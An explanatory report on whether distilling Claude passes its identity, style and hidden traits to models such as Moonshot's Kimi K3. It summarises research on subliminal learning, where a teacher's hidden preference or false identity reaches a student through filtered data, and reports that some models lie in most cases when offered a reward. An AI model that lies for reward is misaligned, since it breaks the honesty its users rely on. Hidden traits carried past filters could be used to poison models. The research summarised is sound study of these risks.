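After Moonshot released Kimi K3, users reported that it sometimes introduced itself as Claude. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a post on LessWrong, reports that on 17 July 2026, K3 identified itself as Claude in 4 of 10 answers when given no instructions about its identity. With only ten answers, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to 69%. On 20 July, K3 did so in none of 40 answers, probably because Moonshot had corrected the behaviour.

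Earlier Kimi models did the same. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a March 2026 survey in which Kimi K2.5 identified itself as another model in 39% of answers. A later survey of 190 models, *Who do LLMs self identify as*, found that about 60% of models gave a wrong name at least once, and that 8% of all answers contained a wrong name. Most models did this rarely, but some named a different company almost every time. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude in at least 95% of cases.

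That consistency is better evidence than a single odd answer, but it does not prove distillation. The instruction-tuned versions of the American model OLMo call themselves ChatGPT just as consistently, and Claude has called itself Qwen and DeepSeek. Any company that distilled Claude could also have replaced the name in its outputs before training on them.

K3's style does not closely match Claude's either. The LessWrong post compared models' answers in situations that tempted them to lie. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used phrases such as "I want to be direct with you" in 88% of answers, K3 in 11% and GPT-5.2 in none. K3 used em dashes in 95% of answers, GPT-5.2 in 92% and Sonnet in none. These features were hand-picked, so the test is limited. A developer could also use Claude's outputs to train a model to code without copying Claude's prose style.

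Moonshot denies that K3 is a copy. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs the company's business with corporate customers, as crediting Moonshot's own architecture. In July, researchers told Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, that evidence of distillation was lacking. Anthropic's September report of 23 million exchanges with Moonshot is much stronger evidence of distillation than any of K3's outputs about its own identity.

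### Traits that pass without appearing in the text

A student might also pick up a trait that nobody can see in its training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the preference. Students trained on the filtered numbers often came to prefer owls too. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), the effect disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

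A little algebra shows why the base model should matter. Suppose a teacher and student start with the same weights, and giving the teacher its preference changes its weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference between them, a small first step of size η changes the student's weights by

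ηJᵀJΔ.

The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject, even random numbers, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's preference and usually moves it closer. This guarantee does not hold for a student with a different base model, because its J is different.

Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in Mistral's Ministral. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a Qwen teacher that preferred Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers.

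In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find it under full training, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

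Tang and colleagues also found that preferences can pass between different base models, though much more weakly. They counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students did, and the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When they had different architectures, 14% did, and the probability typically rose by 2.5 points.

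Other experiments also found weak transfer between model families, at least through numbers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher's preference for cats appeared in 57% to 80% of a Qwen student's answers but only a few percent of a Llama student's. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether traits pass through the scores a model gives when it grades a student. None of the 46 cases with a grader from another family met the study's standard for transfer.

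However, a student model can acquire a teacher's traits, including a false identity, even when the two have different base models. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed all such names from its output. After training on 100,000 examples, a Gemma student ranked GPT as its most likely identity.

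Whether a student picks up its teacher's hidden traits also depends on whether it trains on the teacher's probabilities for each token or only on its text. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on the probabilities learned a hidden numerical task, while one trained only on the text did worse than if it had always guessed the average. Followers that distil closed models usually get only text, and they often train their own base model, so their models should pick up few hidden traits. The risk is higher for companies that build on the same open-weight model and train on its probabilities. Traits visible in the text, such as a tone or an opinion, can pass to any student.

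### What developers change afterwards

A developer can change a student model's behaviour after distillation, for example on political questions. The LessWrong post on Claude's persona tested seven models on six subjects that the Chinese government censors. The four American models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Llama and Gemma, gave uncensored answers more than 95% of the time. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 did so 17% of the time, and Alibaba's Qwen3 never did.

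Moonshot's API blocked 40 of the 48 requests to Kimi K3 before they reached the model. The remaining eight, which were about Xinjiang, got the official Chinese position. Downloading K3 avoids the API's filter, but the answers about Xinjiang suggest that Moonshot also trained some of the restrictions into the model.

Anthropic says it caught Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot using Claude, but none of their models answers like Claude on these subjects. Developers can evidently use distillation and still make their models behave differently. The Chinese models resemble one another on these subjects because their developers are subject to the same government. A customer who wants another view on them can therefore choose between two groups of models rather than seven independent ones.

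In GLM, the difference is also shallow. When researchers added one line telling GLM it was Claude, its share of uncensored answers rose from 17% to 85%. The model had the information but normally withheld it. The same line had no effect on Qwen.

Models don't divide by country on every subject. In tests that offered a reward for lying, K3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 almost never lied, while GLM lied in 63% to 69% of cases, Llama in 74% and Gemma in 87%. K3 was therefore similar to the leading American models on honesty, although it differed greatly from them on politics.

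Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, asked two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 5 to recommend software tools. In English, the three models' recommendations were mostly the same. About 96% of the Chinese models' first choices were Western products, and K3 recommended Claude more often than any other language model. The answers changed when the same questions were asked in Chinese. English text about programming mostly discusses Western tools, so shared training data could explain the agreement in English without distillation.

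### Which tests of pluralism distilled models pass

The table applies the three tests to three models with different histories.

| Model | Ownership | Essential inputs | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Passes, provided no investor controls Moonshot | Passes in part: Moonshot trains its own models but rents chips abroad and allegedly used Claude | Differs from Claude in style and politics, but nobody has measured shared errors |
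| Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling | Passes | Mostly passes: the company pretrained it, and Moonshot can't take back the teacher | Not measured |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | Adds no independent developer, since SpaceX owns Cursor | Depends on Moonshot for its base model | Probably the closest to its source, because it started from Kimi K2.5's weights |

Distillation does not affect ownership. Moonshot sets its own prices, decides what K3 refuses and is subject to Chinese rather than American law, whatever the model learned from Claude. If Anthropic closed a customer's account or doubled its prices, the customer could switch to K3, even if K3 made exactly the same mistakes as Claude.

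Whether a developer passes the inputs test depends mostly on whether the teacher model's owner can withdraw access to it. Thinking Machines Lab can keep using Kimi K2.5 for as long as it likes, but a company that relies on Claude can lose access at any time.

The behaviour test is the hardest to settle, because differences in politics and style reveal little about whether models make the same errors in medicine or software. Researchers could take questions that Claude gets wrong and measure how often K3 gives the same wrong answer. They could then repeat this with a model that is as accurate as K3 but whose developer had not used Claude. If K3 matched 70% of Claude's wrong answers and the other model matched 60%, distillation would explain at most about 10 points of the overlap. The other 60 points would come from whatever the developers have in common, and would remain if distillation stopped.
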